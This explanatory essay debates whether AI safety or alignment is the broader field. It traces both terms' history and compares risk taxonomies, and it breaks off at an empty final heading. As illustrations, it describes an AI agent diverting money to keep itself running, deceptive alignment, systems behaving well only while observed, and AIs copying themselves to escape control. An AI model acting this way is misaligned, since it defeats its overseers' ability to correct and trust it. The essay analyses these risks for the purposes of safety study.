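# Should AI safety be the umbrella field, with misalignment as one risk among several?

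## What do "AI safety" and "misalignment" mean, and what is in dispute?

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. It covers problems as different as criminals using chatbots to write malware and future machines that people could no longer switch off. Misalignment is one of those problems. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that conflict with what its developers or users intend or, in a wider usage, with human interests.

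People who work on the dangers of AI disagree about how misalignment relates to AI safety as a whole. Under the umbrella framing, misalignment is one of several risks the field covers, along with deliberate misuse, ordinary error, and harms from competition or social change. Under the misalignment-centred framing, misalignment is the field's main problem, and other work matters to the extent that it helps address it.

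Writers use "AI safety" in both a broad and a narrow sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses it broadly. Its priorities include cyber attacks, biological weapons, child sexual abuse material, chatbots' effects on mental health, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus on what counts as AI safety research. They cite one group of researchers who used the term much more narrowly, taking "the AI safety problem" to be that advanced systems may threaten the survival of the human species or permanently disempower it. They also note that Wikipedia's entry first defines the field by accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that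 it is particularly concerned with existential risk. Existential risk covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as survival under a tyranny that people can never overthrow.

### What it means for a system to be aligned

A common starting point is a definition from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." This property is called intent alignment. Christiano also used the term on the podcast AXRP (2021), where he described a system as misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want.

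The word "trying" limits the definition to motives and leaves out knowledge and ability. Christiano compared the system to a human assistant who works as hard as possible for an employer. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction or overlook a bad side effect and still be aligned. In his example, the assistant thinks the employer likes apples and goes out to buy some, when the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, despite the mistake, because they were trying to get what the employer wanted.

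Christiano admitted that the definition was "extremely imprecise". It is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to a machine-learning system. He thought it a mistake to equate the motive with whatever objective the training optimised, because evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, and it would be wrong to conclude that people are out to maximise it. He found "what H wants" even more troublesome than "trying".

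Intent alignment also leaves open whether what H wants is good. Value alignment is the stronger requirement that a system act on values that are good for people generally, not only for whoever directs it. The essay *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* draws a similar contrast, though in terms of a single person's values. A translation app only has to translate on request. But if people hand real power to an agent that acts unprompted, and its values differ somewhat from theirs, they may not get that power back. Value alignment also requires deciding whose values to use. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that a person's goals, interests and stated preferences can diverge, and that combining many people's preferences into one collective interest raises mathematical difficulties.

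*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the intent of its developer, rather than its operator. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) Harm counts as "knowing" if the reason for it lies somewhere in the system or its training, where the system could in principle pick it up. A system that rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority is therefore misaligned, and so is a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. A chatbot that jokes about death to somebody at a funeral is not misaligned if nobody told it about the funeral. Bristow and colleagues had already objected to using the word this broadly, because they consider it a euphemism to call a biased decision about someone's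 job or credit score a mere "misalignment".

### One bank transfer, four causes

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to pay its suppliers, and the agent sends €200,000 to the wrong account. The loss is the same whatever the cause, but what the company should do next depends on why it happened.

Perhaps a thief stole an employee's password and told the agent to make the payment. This is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. The agent may even have been aligned by Christiano's definition, if the thief counts as its operator. The remedies are mostly to keep such people away from the agent, through access restrictions and monitoring, and to train it to refuse suspicious requests.

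Or there was no thief, and the agent misread a 1 as a 7 in the account number on an invoice. This is a mistake, which some authors call an accident or a malfunction, because the agent was trying to pay the right supplier. Shah and colleagues recommend ordinary safety engineering for such cases: testing the system, making it more capable, introducing it in stages, and putting its actions through a separate check before they take effect.

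Suppose instead that the agent read the invoice correctly and understood its instructions, but in training it had acquired the aim of keeping itself running, so it moved the money to an account from which it could rent servers. This is misalignment. Greater competence would have prevented the misreading, but here it could make matters worse, because a more capable agent would be better at hiding the transfer. Shah and colleagues propose that developers oversee training well enough that the system does not learn such aims and, in case that fails, surround it with the kind of security a firm would use against an untrusted insider.

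In the last version, thousands of agents each manage their owner's savings under orders to keep them safe. A rumour spreads that a bank is weak, each agent sensibly withdraws its owner's deposit, and by evening the bank has failed. No thief directed the agents, and each understood its instructions and did what its owner wanted. This is structural risk, meaning harm that arises from interactions among many people, firms, states and AI systems, with no single culprit or faulty system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed the structural perspective because policy discussion at the time divided AI risks into only misuse and accidents. They suggest asking whether a change in one agent's behaviour would have made much difference. They remark that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Retraining one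 agent would not have saved the bank, but deposit insurance or a limit on automated withdrawals might have.

Real cases fit these categories less neatly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which commentators first blamed on the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and because they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. So the apparent accident had a structural cause. Shah and colleagues similarly decline to call their four areas a categorisation, because the areas overlap and do not cover everything. They would overlap if, for instance, a misaligned system recruited a criminal to help it smuggle a copy of itself out of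 the company that built it.

### The two framings, as their defenders hold them

Defenders of the umbrella framing can point out that only one of the bank story's four versions is a failure of alignment in the sense of an agent with aims of its own. An agent that faithfully served whoever was logged in would have paid the thief, and faithful agents caused the run on the bank. Defenders can argue that each of the four dangers calls for its own remedies, and that a field devoted to safety should look for all of them, without claiming that the dangers are equally grave. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* adds that people who equate "solve alignment" with preventing catastrophe treat as settled whose intentions or values the systems will serve. Bristow and colleagues object to the narrow usage on moral grounds, because limiting "safety" to human extinction implies that biased policing software is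 not a safety matter for the people it harms.

Defenders of the misalignment-centred framing can grant nearly all of this, because their claim is about what happens once AI systems become much more capable than people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, on the prospect that autonomous agents far more intelligent than humans, with conflicting goals, could leave humanity as only "Earth's second most powerful 'species'". On this view, a company can recover from a theft and a government can rescue a bank, but nobody can repair the damage if machines that nobody can correct hold power. Every other safeguard would therefore depend on alignment, and it would be reasonable to judge other work by how much it contributes to alignment.

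Much then depends on how likely such machines are. Bristow and colleagues identify this probability as a root disagreement in a related dispute between alignment researchers and the AI ethics community, which is concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and related social harms. Disputes about urgency and money follow from it. The dispute over whether AI safety should be the umbrella field divides people somewhat differently, because someone can think loss of control quite likely and still want the umbrella. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* rejects equating safety with alignment, although its author had worried about existential risk from AI for years before most of the profession took it seriously.

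### Classification, priority and naming

People tend to mix up three questions in this dispute: whether misalignment is one category of risk among several, which category deserves the most effort, and which label to use in public. Each question calls for different evidence. A classification is good if it groups dangers that have similar causes or remedies. Priority depends on how probable and severe each danger is, and on how much an extra researcher could do about it. The choice of label depends on what listeners take it to mean, which someone could find out by asking them.

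Shah and colleagues show that a broad classification of risks is consistent with a narrow priority. They list four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) but work only on the first two. They set mistakes aside because they expect existing engineering practice to make severe harm from them much less likely, and structural risks because these often need tailor-made solutions and new institutions that an AI developer cannot supply. Within misalignment, they worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system knowingly pursues a long-term goal of its own and deliberately disempowers people to reach it. Another team could adopt the same four areas and spend its whole budget on preventing engineered pandemics.

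The question of naming is just as separate from the other two. Both "AI safety" and "AI alignment" have shifted in meaning, and people choose between them for various reasons. In an online discussion, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, one participant calls their job "AGI Safety" but spends most of it on the alignment problem. The same participant can imagine safety without alignment, if people locked a system away securely, and alignment without safety, if a system meant well but was careless. Another, who teaches undergraduates at Smith College, prefers "AI safety" because it is far clearer to newcomers. His preference is based on his audience and doesn't commit him to a view about which risk is worst.

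Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily settle the others. An aligned system can still help a thief, so misalignment is not the only category of risk, but it doesn't follow that misalignment deserves less effort than theft. Even if misalignment were the gravest danger, that wouldn't mean the whole field should be presented to the public as "alignment".

### Why the boundary of a field matters

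The answers are logically independent, but a name or definition can still affect where money and attention go. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a discipline influence what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge one another's research, and whom the public and politicians treat as experts. These effects grow once journals, conferences and funding bodies organise themselves around those boundaries. In their view, any harm from a concept would come indirectly, through decisions about which projects to support and whom to consult. They use this reasoning to argue for a very broad field.

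Zwetsloot and Dafoe noticed in 2019 that how people classify AI risk affects which experts they consult. People who thought about AI risk as misuse looked for lessons from biotechnology and other fields whose discoveries can be used as weapons, while people who thought about accidents turned to machine-learning scientists and engineers. Hardly anyone consulted the social scientists and historians who study how wars or segregation can come about without anyone intending them. In the bank example, an official who classifies the run as an accident will call a software engineer, although an economist would be more useful.

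The argument turns bitter over funding. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, but some researchers protested that it dwelt on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing. Bristow and colleagues trace the anger partly to money. They say researchers in AI ethics believe that work on existential risk diverts funds and talent from their work, while some on the alignment side deny that there is such an imbalance.

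## How did the field come to be called both "AI safety" and "AI alignment"?

The field inherited both names largely from a small circle of people who worried about machines more intelligent than humans. They had earlier called their goal "Friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, set out the idea in 2001 in a long document called *Creating Friendly AI*. A Friendly AI would go on wanting what is good for people even after it had improved itself so far that nobody could force it to. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and within two years it had also adopted a new word for its goal.

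### "AI safety" as a kind of engineering

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was among the first to propose a field with "AI safety" in its name. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (Yampolskiy, 2013), he argued against machine ethics, the attempt to give machines moral judgement. People disagree about ethics, he wrote, so no moral code for machines would satisfy all of humanity. He added that a machine that behaved as morally as humans would still sometimes behave immorally. He wanted engineers to build machines that are safe and law-abiding by design instead, and he called this new field "AI Safety Engineering".

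He mostly had superintelligent machines in mind. He already spoke of "AI safety research" as something that existed, and he saw locking a superintelligent system inside sealed hardware as its common theme. Under his own protocol, people would ask such a system only questions they could eventually answer without it. For example, scientists with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to test, could ask which to try first. The answer is a single bit, so it would be hard to hide a message in it, and a wrong answer leaves the scientists no worse off than an unlucky guess. He saw no ethical problem with software that sorts mail, but he argued that research on artificial general intelligence was unethical, partly because it might lead to human extinction.

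The terms "safety" and "Friendly" overlapped in these years. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, who was at the Singularity Institute, called for a science of safety engineering whose products would have "human-friendly values". A few years later Yampolskiy was using "AI safety" more broadly. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), he and Spellchecker collected reported failures of existing AI systems and counted them as safety failures. They rated failures of these narrow systems about as serious as cybersecurity failures, and put failures of general AI in a different class.

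### Where "alignment" came from

In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, contributed an essay to a debate on Edge, a science discussion website. He feared machines that would be very good at pursuing an objective that did not match human values, and he called the task of making them match "the value alignment problem". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Russell advised, publicised the essay within weeks. Its *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) presented the essay as a warning about AI and a call for researchers to rethink their goals.

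In another piece for Edge, Russell accepted that machines with the wrong values might end the human species if they were more capable than people. But he gave a "much more immediate" reason for the research: household robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values. For example, a robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning should learn that the owner values coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter had already used the phrase "value alignment" in 2002, but it got little notice.

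MIRI was using the word "aligned" by December 2014, although researchers often say it took the word from Russell in 2015. On 23 December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a report by two of its researchers. The report calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". It appeared only weeks after Russell's essay, and the dates alone can't show who influenced whom. A MIRI staff member later recalled that the institute had coordinated with Russell on the term, and that it wanted to replace "Friendly AI" because that name made the problem sound as if it were only about giving a machine good values.

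The 2014 report fits that recollection. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Only the second of these challenges is about choosing good values. Russell soon moved to other labels. His 2015 paper with Dewey and Tegmark was titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, and in his 2019 book he wrote of "the problem of control".

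### When alignment was the umbrella

MIRI first defined alignment as a property that a machine might have. On Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped create, the word came to mean a whole field. In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky calls it the "overarching" topic of how to develop advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". He includes even forecasts of how fast an AI might gain ability in the theory of alignment, and he treats Russell's "value alignment" as the main subproblem within the field.

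Yudkowsky also explains why he does not call this field AI safety. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because staying up is part of what it means to build a bridge. He thinks pointing an AI in the right direction should likewise be part of building it, whereas "safety" suggests an extra added afterwards. His other comparison is with a rocket, which somebody has to point somewhere once it exists.

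Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2014 report, goes further in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*. He objects to being called an AI safety researcher because making an advanced system "safe" is only one part of the problem he works on, and a useless machine could be safe. Soares therefore treats safety as part of alignment, the reverse of making safety the umbrella field. He admits that "alignment" is itself "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he may soon need another word.

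Paul Christiano, whose narrower definition of intent alignment dates from 2018, rejects the Arbital definition as "extremely bad". In the comments on *A note on terminology*, he points out that almost everyone who works on AI believes their work helps it produce good outcomes, so almost everyone would count as an alignment researcher. The definition would include AI ethics, and even work that makes systems more capable if greater capability led to better results.

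In the same exchange, Christiano first suspected that the Arbital page was later than his own use of the term, but he withdrew this after realising he had misread its date. The opposing commenter traced the page to 2015 but offered as evidence a screenshot of an edit from January 2017, so 2017 is the safer date. On either date, the broad meaning came before Christiano's definition. He still has a point about the years before the page, since MIRI's 2014 definition is close to his in spirit. He doubts that people at the time had any settled broader meaning in mind.

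Meanwhile, the term "AI safety" was gaining a following among machine-learning researchers. In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, including Christiano, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They defined their subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Their example was an office cleaning robot that might knock over a vase or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up. They mentioned worries about superintelligence but thought that researchers could discuss accidents more precisely without bringing up superintelligence.

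"Alignment" then became established as the name of a blog, a newsletter and a forum. Christiano moved his blog to ai-alignment.com in 2017. Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research, in April 2018, and the team behind the website LessWrong opened the Alignment Forum for technical discussion that July. Readers did not have to accept one definition of the word to use any of these. A commenter on *A note on terminology* says that the forum's intended subject was always technical work to stop AI from killing everyone, and that it hosts alignment research only where it is relevant to that work.

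### A product feature

For the first few years that the term "alignment" was in use, most AI researchers either ignored the problem it named or thought it silly. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the AI researcher David Krueger describes how language models changed their minds. OpenAI released GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2020. Its developers had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, so it did not follow instructions, although it could do many tasks if a user set them up cleverly. For example, a plain request for the French word for "apple" might fail. But if the user typed a list that paired "strawberry" with "fraise" and "orange" with "orange", then wrote "apple" and left the other side blank, GPT-3 would probably continue with "pomme".

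Developers closed that gap with further training. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers, and the developers used the rankings to train the model to give answers that people preferred. OpenAI announced the results in January 2022 under the title "Aligning language models to follow instructions". Its testers preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Companies now had a commercial reason to fund alignment, because it improved their products.

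Krueger thinks the meaning of "alignment" shifted along with the funding, from getting language models to *want* to do what people want to getting them to do it. A model can fail to do what people want simply because it lacks knowledge. A contributor to *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* expects people outside OpenAI and DeepMind to generally agree that teaching GPT to understand and follow instructions is capability work, not alignment.

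That conclusion seems premature for GPT-3. The model could already translate, and the new training mostly changed how it used that ability, which is closer to changing what it was trying to do than to teaching it a new skill. But the training rewarded answers that people liked, and a model could learn to give such answers for many reasons. Only some of those reasons would still apply to a model powerful enough to act without human control.

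### "AI existential safety" and "AI notkilleveryoneism"

By this time, listeners could not reliably tell from either name that the speaker was worried about human extinction, so some researchers added the word "existential". Andrew Critch and Krueger used "existential safety" in the title of ARCHES, a research agenda they published in 2020. Krueger says that people promoted the term to stop the dilution of "AI safety". He was a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, and he gives the example of his counterpart there, Yarin Gal, who accepted the label "AI safety" for himself but not "AI existential safety".

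Others used the joke name "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is ugly but hard to mistake for work on self-driving cars or chatbot manners. One commenter on *A note on terminology* would happily rename the Alignment Forum after a pronounceable variant, if someone could find one. The same commenter complains that "AI safety" often means self-driving cars in practice and also gets confused with "community safety", which is about harassment. Another replies that few researchers at the leading laboratories still work on cars, and that any term that becomes mainstream will lose some of its force. According to a further reply, even "catastrophic risk" could come to cover accidents that kill dozens of people.

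Krueger wrote *A note on terminology* in 2023 to get his colleagues to stop using "alignment" for three different things: getting AI to do what people want, getting it to *try* to do what they want (intent alignment), and the community trying to prevent human extinction. He wanted the word to mean only intent alignment. He thought that getting AI to do what people want describes most AI research, and that calling the community "alignment" makes intent alignment look like the only way to reduce the risk of extinction.

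### Krueger's case against both words

Krueger returned to the subject in 2026 with a pair of posts. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* opens with a researcher who had recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, he had described "AI alignment" as the newer and more popular term, and the one more specific to existential risk.

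By his account, people who feared extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 and broadened it to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, because they wanted other researchers to take them seriously. He cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. The strategy partly worked, but it blurred the term's meaning. For a while people distinguished "short-term" from "long-term" safety. This grouped AI ethics with preventing car crashes, although the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other, and implied that existential risk was far off. Now "AI safety" is again shorthand for existential safety, even though it covers more.

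Krueger worries more about political attacks on the term "AI safety" than about its vagueness, and he does not think confusion over it has done great damage to the debate. He accuses the Trump administration and technology companies of treating AI safety as a form of "wokeness", which lets them dismiss widely shared concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He says early safety work on language models made this easier because so much of it dealt with racial and gender bias. He also connects the attacks with a move to rename some of the work "AI security".

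He considers "alignment" much worse. His largest complaint in the second post is that people confuse whether a system is aligned with whether they can tell that it is. He calls the problem of telling the assurance problem, and thinks it may be harder than aligning the system. Developers train an AI by rewarding good behaviour and discouraging bad, rather than by writing goals into it, so they are unsure what goals it has actually learned. He argues that when a company announces that its model is well aligned, it is reporting an impression without convincing proof.

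The first MIRI report on alignment had already drawn this distinction. Soares and Fallenstein warned that it is not enough for a system to seem to meet their three challenges, and that people also need a theoretical understanding of why they should trust it. They described a search program that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, the program turned tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Anyone who checked only the output would have thought the design worked, but it might have failed in another room. The assurance problem was part of the subject from the beginning, and people lost sight of it when they began to call products aligned.

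Krueger also complains that people talk of AIs as simply aligned or not, when all of them misbehave sometimes and nobody knows how much misbehaviour is tolerable. People also treat intent alignment and value alignment as the same thing. They assume that today's methods will work on far more intelligent systems, which might deceive their testers, or might be entirely different from current ones because other AIs designed them. And they assume that solving alignment would prevent catastrophe, although companies or would-be dictators could still cause one with perfectly obedient AIs. He says each of these mistakes makes the situation look better than it is.

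The last complaint depends on which definition a person starts from. Yudkowsky defines the field by good outcomes, so under his definition it is correct to say that solving alignment would prevent catastrophe. The danger comes from switching definitions partway through an argument. A company can show that its model follows instructions, call this progress on alignment, and leave listeners with reassurance that would be justified only if "alignment" were meant in the broad sense.

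### Which meaning came first?

In Krueger's history, the concern with existential risk came before the broad meaning of "AI safety". A rival account holds that AI safety descends from safety engineering, the discipline that keeps aircraft and power stations from failing, and that the concern with extinction was added later. If Krueger is right, people adopted the umbrella framing as a compromise for the sake of appearances, whereas the rival account would mean that those who put misalignment at the centre are newcomers who narrowed an older field.

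The rival story has some support. When Yampolskiy proposed his new field, he cited Diana Gordon's work from 1998 to 2004 on guaranteeing the behaviour of adaptive software agents, and said that concrete work in the area had begun with it. He also meant the word "engineering" literally and wanted practising computer scientists to take over from philosophers. But it was Yampolskiy who classed Gordon's research as AI safety, in a chapter that he ends by warning of a threat to humanity's existence.

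A history of three branches of AI research also counts against the rival story that AI safety grew out of safety engineering. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traces each branch to the harm its members feared: extinction for AI safety, inequality for fair machine learning, and physical accidents for work on robots, automated vehicles and power grids. The third branch inherited its use of mathematical checking and backup systems from fields such as aerospace. On this account, safety engineering did shape AI research, but through a branch that developed alongside AI safety under another name. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the paper defines AI safety from the outset as a field concerned with the values of future systems. If it had counted work on self-driving cars as AI safety, it would have traced the field to a different origin.

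Krueger's account fits the order of events better, but people were already using "AI safety" for the dangers of superintelligence by 2013, so 2015 can only be when the term spread or broadened. His claim about motive rests mainly on his own recollection. He presents it as his view, and he had already made it in the comments on his 2023 note, where he called "AI safety" a "somewhat successful bid for more mainstream acceptance". In 2013 Yampolskiy openly sought mainstream acceptance for the topic, urging readers to found journals and conferences, but he did not hide the extinction risk to get it.

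Those who widened the subject may have welcomed the respectability, but they also gave other reasons. Russell thought that household robots would need human values, and Amodei, Olah and their colleagues thought that studying ordinary accidents allowed more precise research.

The documents suggest that people who feared superintelligence borrowed the word "safety" from engineers, and that within a few years they and others were applying it to ordinary machines. "Alignment" had both broad and narrow uses almost from the start. Russell applied it to household robots as well as superintelligence, while MIRI's first definition covered only machines smarter than humans. The original meaning of "safety" therefore gives some support to those who centre the field on misalignment, but the original meaning of "alignment" gives little to either side.

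## Where do lists of AI risks put misalignment?

Nearly all of the best-known lists of AI risks count misalignment as one danger among several, so their classifications fit the umbrella framing. They differ in where they place it. Some treat misalignment as a kind of accident, some give it its own category, and the European Union's list treats it as a cause that can lead to several kinds of harm.

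Researchers drew up four of the lists. In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure as a third category alongside the older two, accidents and misuse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Shah and colleagues chose misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), by a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects the risks named in earlier documents. Its March 2026 edition holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

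Others wrote for governments or the public. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary 2025 code of practice that makers of the most advanced AI models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to inform governments. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, set out his own list in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The exception to the general pattern is *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which treats alignment as the broader field and much of AI safety as part of it.

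| Classification | What it divides by | Where misalignment falls | Do the categories overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) | The last cause before the harm, plus the surrounding incentives | Under accidents | Yes: the Uber crash was an accident with a structural cause |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) | Cause: intentional, structural, accidental or internal to the AI | Under rogue AIs | Yes: a race can lead to leaks, and leaks to malicious use |
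| Shah and colleagues (2025) | Who, if anyone, has bad intent | In an area of its own | Yes, and some harms fit none of them |
| Slattery and colleagues (2026 edition) | Cause in one scheme, type of harm in another | In a subdomain of "AI system safety, failures and limitations" | The types of harm do, though each risk gets only one code |
| European Commission (2025) | Outcome, with a separate list of sources | Among the sources, chiefly of loss of control | Yes, in some cases |
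| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious intent, technical failure or wide social effect | Under malfunctions, as a route to loss of control | Yes: an attacker can exploit a malfunction |
| Amodei (2026) | Who would wield an AI's power, and for what | Under autonomy risks | Yes: a dictator's AI could turn on him |
| Ji and colleagues (2023) | The aims of research | It is the whole subject | Yes: interpretability also helps with control |

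### An accident or an adversary?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described accident risks as harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Their typical case was a self-driving car that crashes because it misunderstands its surroundings. Harm from a machine that pursued aims nobody had given it would also count as an accident under this definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly puts loss of control under malfunctions, next to ordinary unreliability, and discusses misalignment as one possible cause of loss of control.

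Hendrycks and colleagues separated organisational risks from rogue AIs. Their organisational risks are accidents like the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, which are more likely in organisations with a weak safety culture. They put AI systems that escape human control under rogue AIs, because such a system would resist attempts to contain it. It could, for example, make backup copies of itself in case somebody removed it. They also point to Volkswagen, whose engine software produced low emissions only during laboratory tests, and warn that an AI system could likewise behave well only while somebody was watching.

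Shah and colleagues make the same distinction. They want to group risks by the remedies they call for, and they say that an adversary drives both misuse (the user) and misalignment (the AI), but not mistakes. A misaligned AI that recognises a test can wait until the test is over to misbehave, whereas mistakes have no tendency to disappear during tests. That seems a good reason to keep misalignment apart from ordinary accidents.

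But both groups then fill the category with cases in which nobody is hiding anything. Hendrycks and colleagues include an AI that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game in 2016. The AI could score points by hitting targets, so it circled in one spot hitting the same three, crashed into other boats, set its own on fire and never finished the race. They also include an algorithm that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. It used past healthcare costs to measure illness. Less money had been spent on black patients than on others with the same needs, so the algorithm picked out fewer than half as many black patients as it should have. Most people would call this discrimination, which is a separate domain in the MIT repository. The remedies are also fairly ordinary, such as choosing a better measure of illness and checking the results by race.

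So the argument from remedies supports a category for systems that would work against their overseers, which is narrower than the categories these authors drew. The *International AI Safety Report*'s term "malfunction" fits the boat and the hospital algorithm well enough, but it is a poor fit for a system that deceives its testers, since such a system might be working very well toward its own goals.

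*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists misalignment alongside misuse and systemic risks, and puts accidents in a later group with race dynamics and indifference. It classes deception and power-seeking, which many people would consider the most worrying signs of misalignment, as dangerous capabilities instead. This makes some sense, since an AI's ability to deceive could be useful to a spy as well as to a misaligned AI.

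### Outcomes and causes

According to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the EU code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. All four are outcomes, and misalignment isn't among them.

The European Commission's chapter puts misalignment in a separate list of sources of risk, among the tendencies a model may have. The list has two entries for it, misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values, which correspond roughly to failures of intent alignment and value alignment. Other entries include discriminatory bias, unreliability, disregard for the law and collusion with other models. The chapter mentions misalignment in its definition of loss of control, but a misaligned model could also cause other harms, such as manipulating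 voters or attacking a power grid.

Shah and colleagues avoided dividing risks by outcomes such as cyber offence or loss of control, because they were looking for common remedies. The two schemes can be combined in a table, with cyber offence as a row and misuse and misalignment as two of the columns. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could bring down a hospital's computers will start with the outcome, but an engineer who has to prevent it needs to know whether the cause is misuse or misalignment, because blocking a criminal's account does not stop a model that attacks hospitals unprompted.

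The term "systemic risk" is particularly confusing because different sources define it differently. The EU code defines it as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, which includes help with biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for wide social effects, such as those on jobs and people's autonomy, and puts biological weapons under malicious use. Slattery and colleagues call such problems "jingle jangle fallacies", a term from psychology for using one name for different things or different names for one thing.

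Structural risk is the most loosely defined category in any of the lists. For Zwetsloot and Dafoe it was mainly about incentives. They cite the theory, which historians still dispute, that European railways helped cause the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the trains, and they worked as intended. Hendrycks and colleagues concentrate on competition between companies and between armies. Other writers would add gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence without any system rebelling. None of the EU's four compulsory risks is structural in this sense, though the code mentions concentration of power as an example of something companies should consider.

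### The developer as the culprit

Amodei builds his list by imagining that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, has appeared somewhere in the world, and asking what would worry a national security adviser about it. The country might have hostile aims of its own. Terrorists or criminals might use its talents to destroy things, or a dictator or a company might use them to seize power. Even a peaceful country might put everyone else out of work, or change the world so fast that other things went wrong. Misalignment falls under the first worry, which Amodei calls autonomy risks.

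His list separates two kinds of misuse that most other lists combine. The distinction is useful because the two kinds need different remedies. A company can deny a terrorist access to its model, but access restrictions can't prevent misuse by the company itself or by a government that already has the model.

It also exposes a gap in the scheme of Shah and colleagues. As they define them, misuse by a user and misalignment both go against the developer's intent. If the head of an AI company ordered its systems to help overthrow a government, the developer would intend the harm, so it would not count as misuse, misalignment or a mistake. It could hardly be structural either, since one person would plainly be to blame. The DeepMind team did warn that its areas don't cover everything, but this is a large omission. A company writing about its own safety plans may naturally assume that the developer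 means well.

Negligence is hard to classify for similar reasons. A company might know that its new model could slip out of control and release it anyway to beat a rival. Calling that misuse would be odd, since nobody wanted any harm, and calling it an accident makes it sound like bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to covering it, because they treat both competitive pressure and poor safety culture as sources of risk in themselves. In one of their examples, a race leads a company to spend less on information security, somebody leaks its AI system, and a person who wants to do harm with it gets hold of it. That example involves three of their four sources of risk, whether or not the system was aligned.

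### What the MIT repository counted

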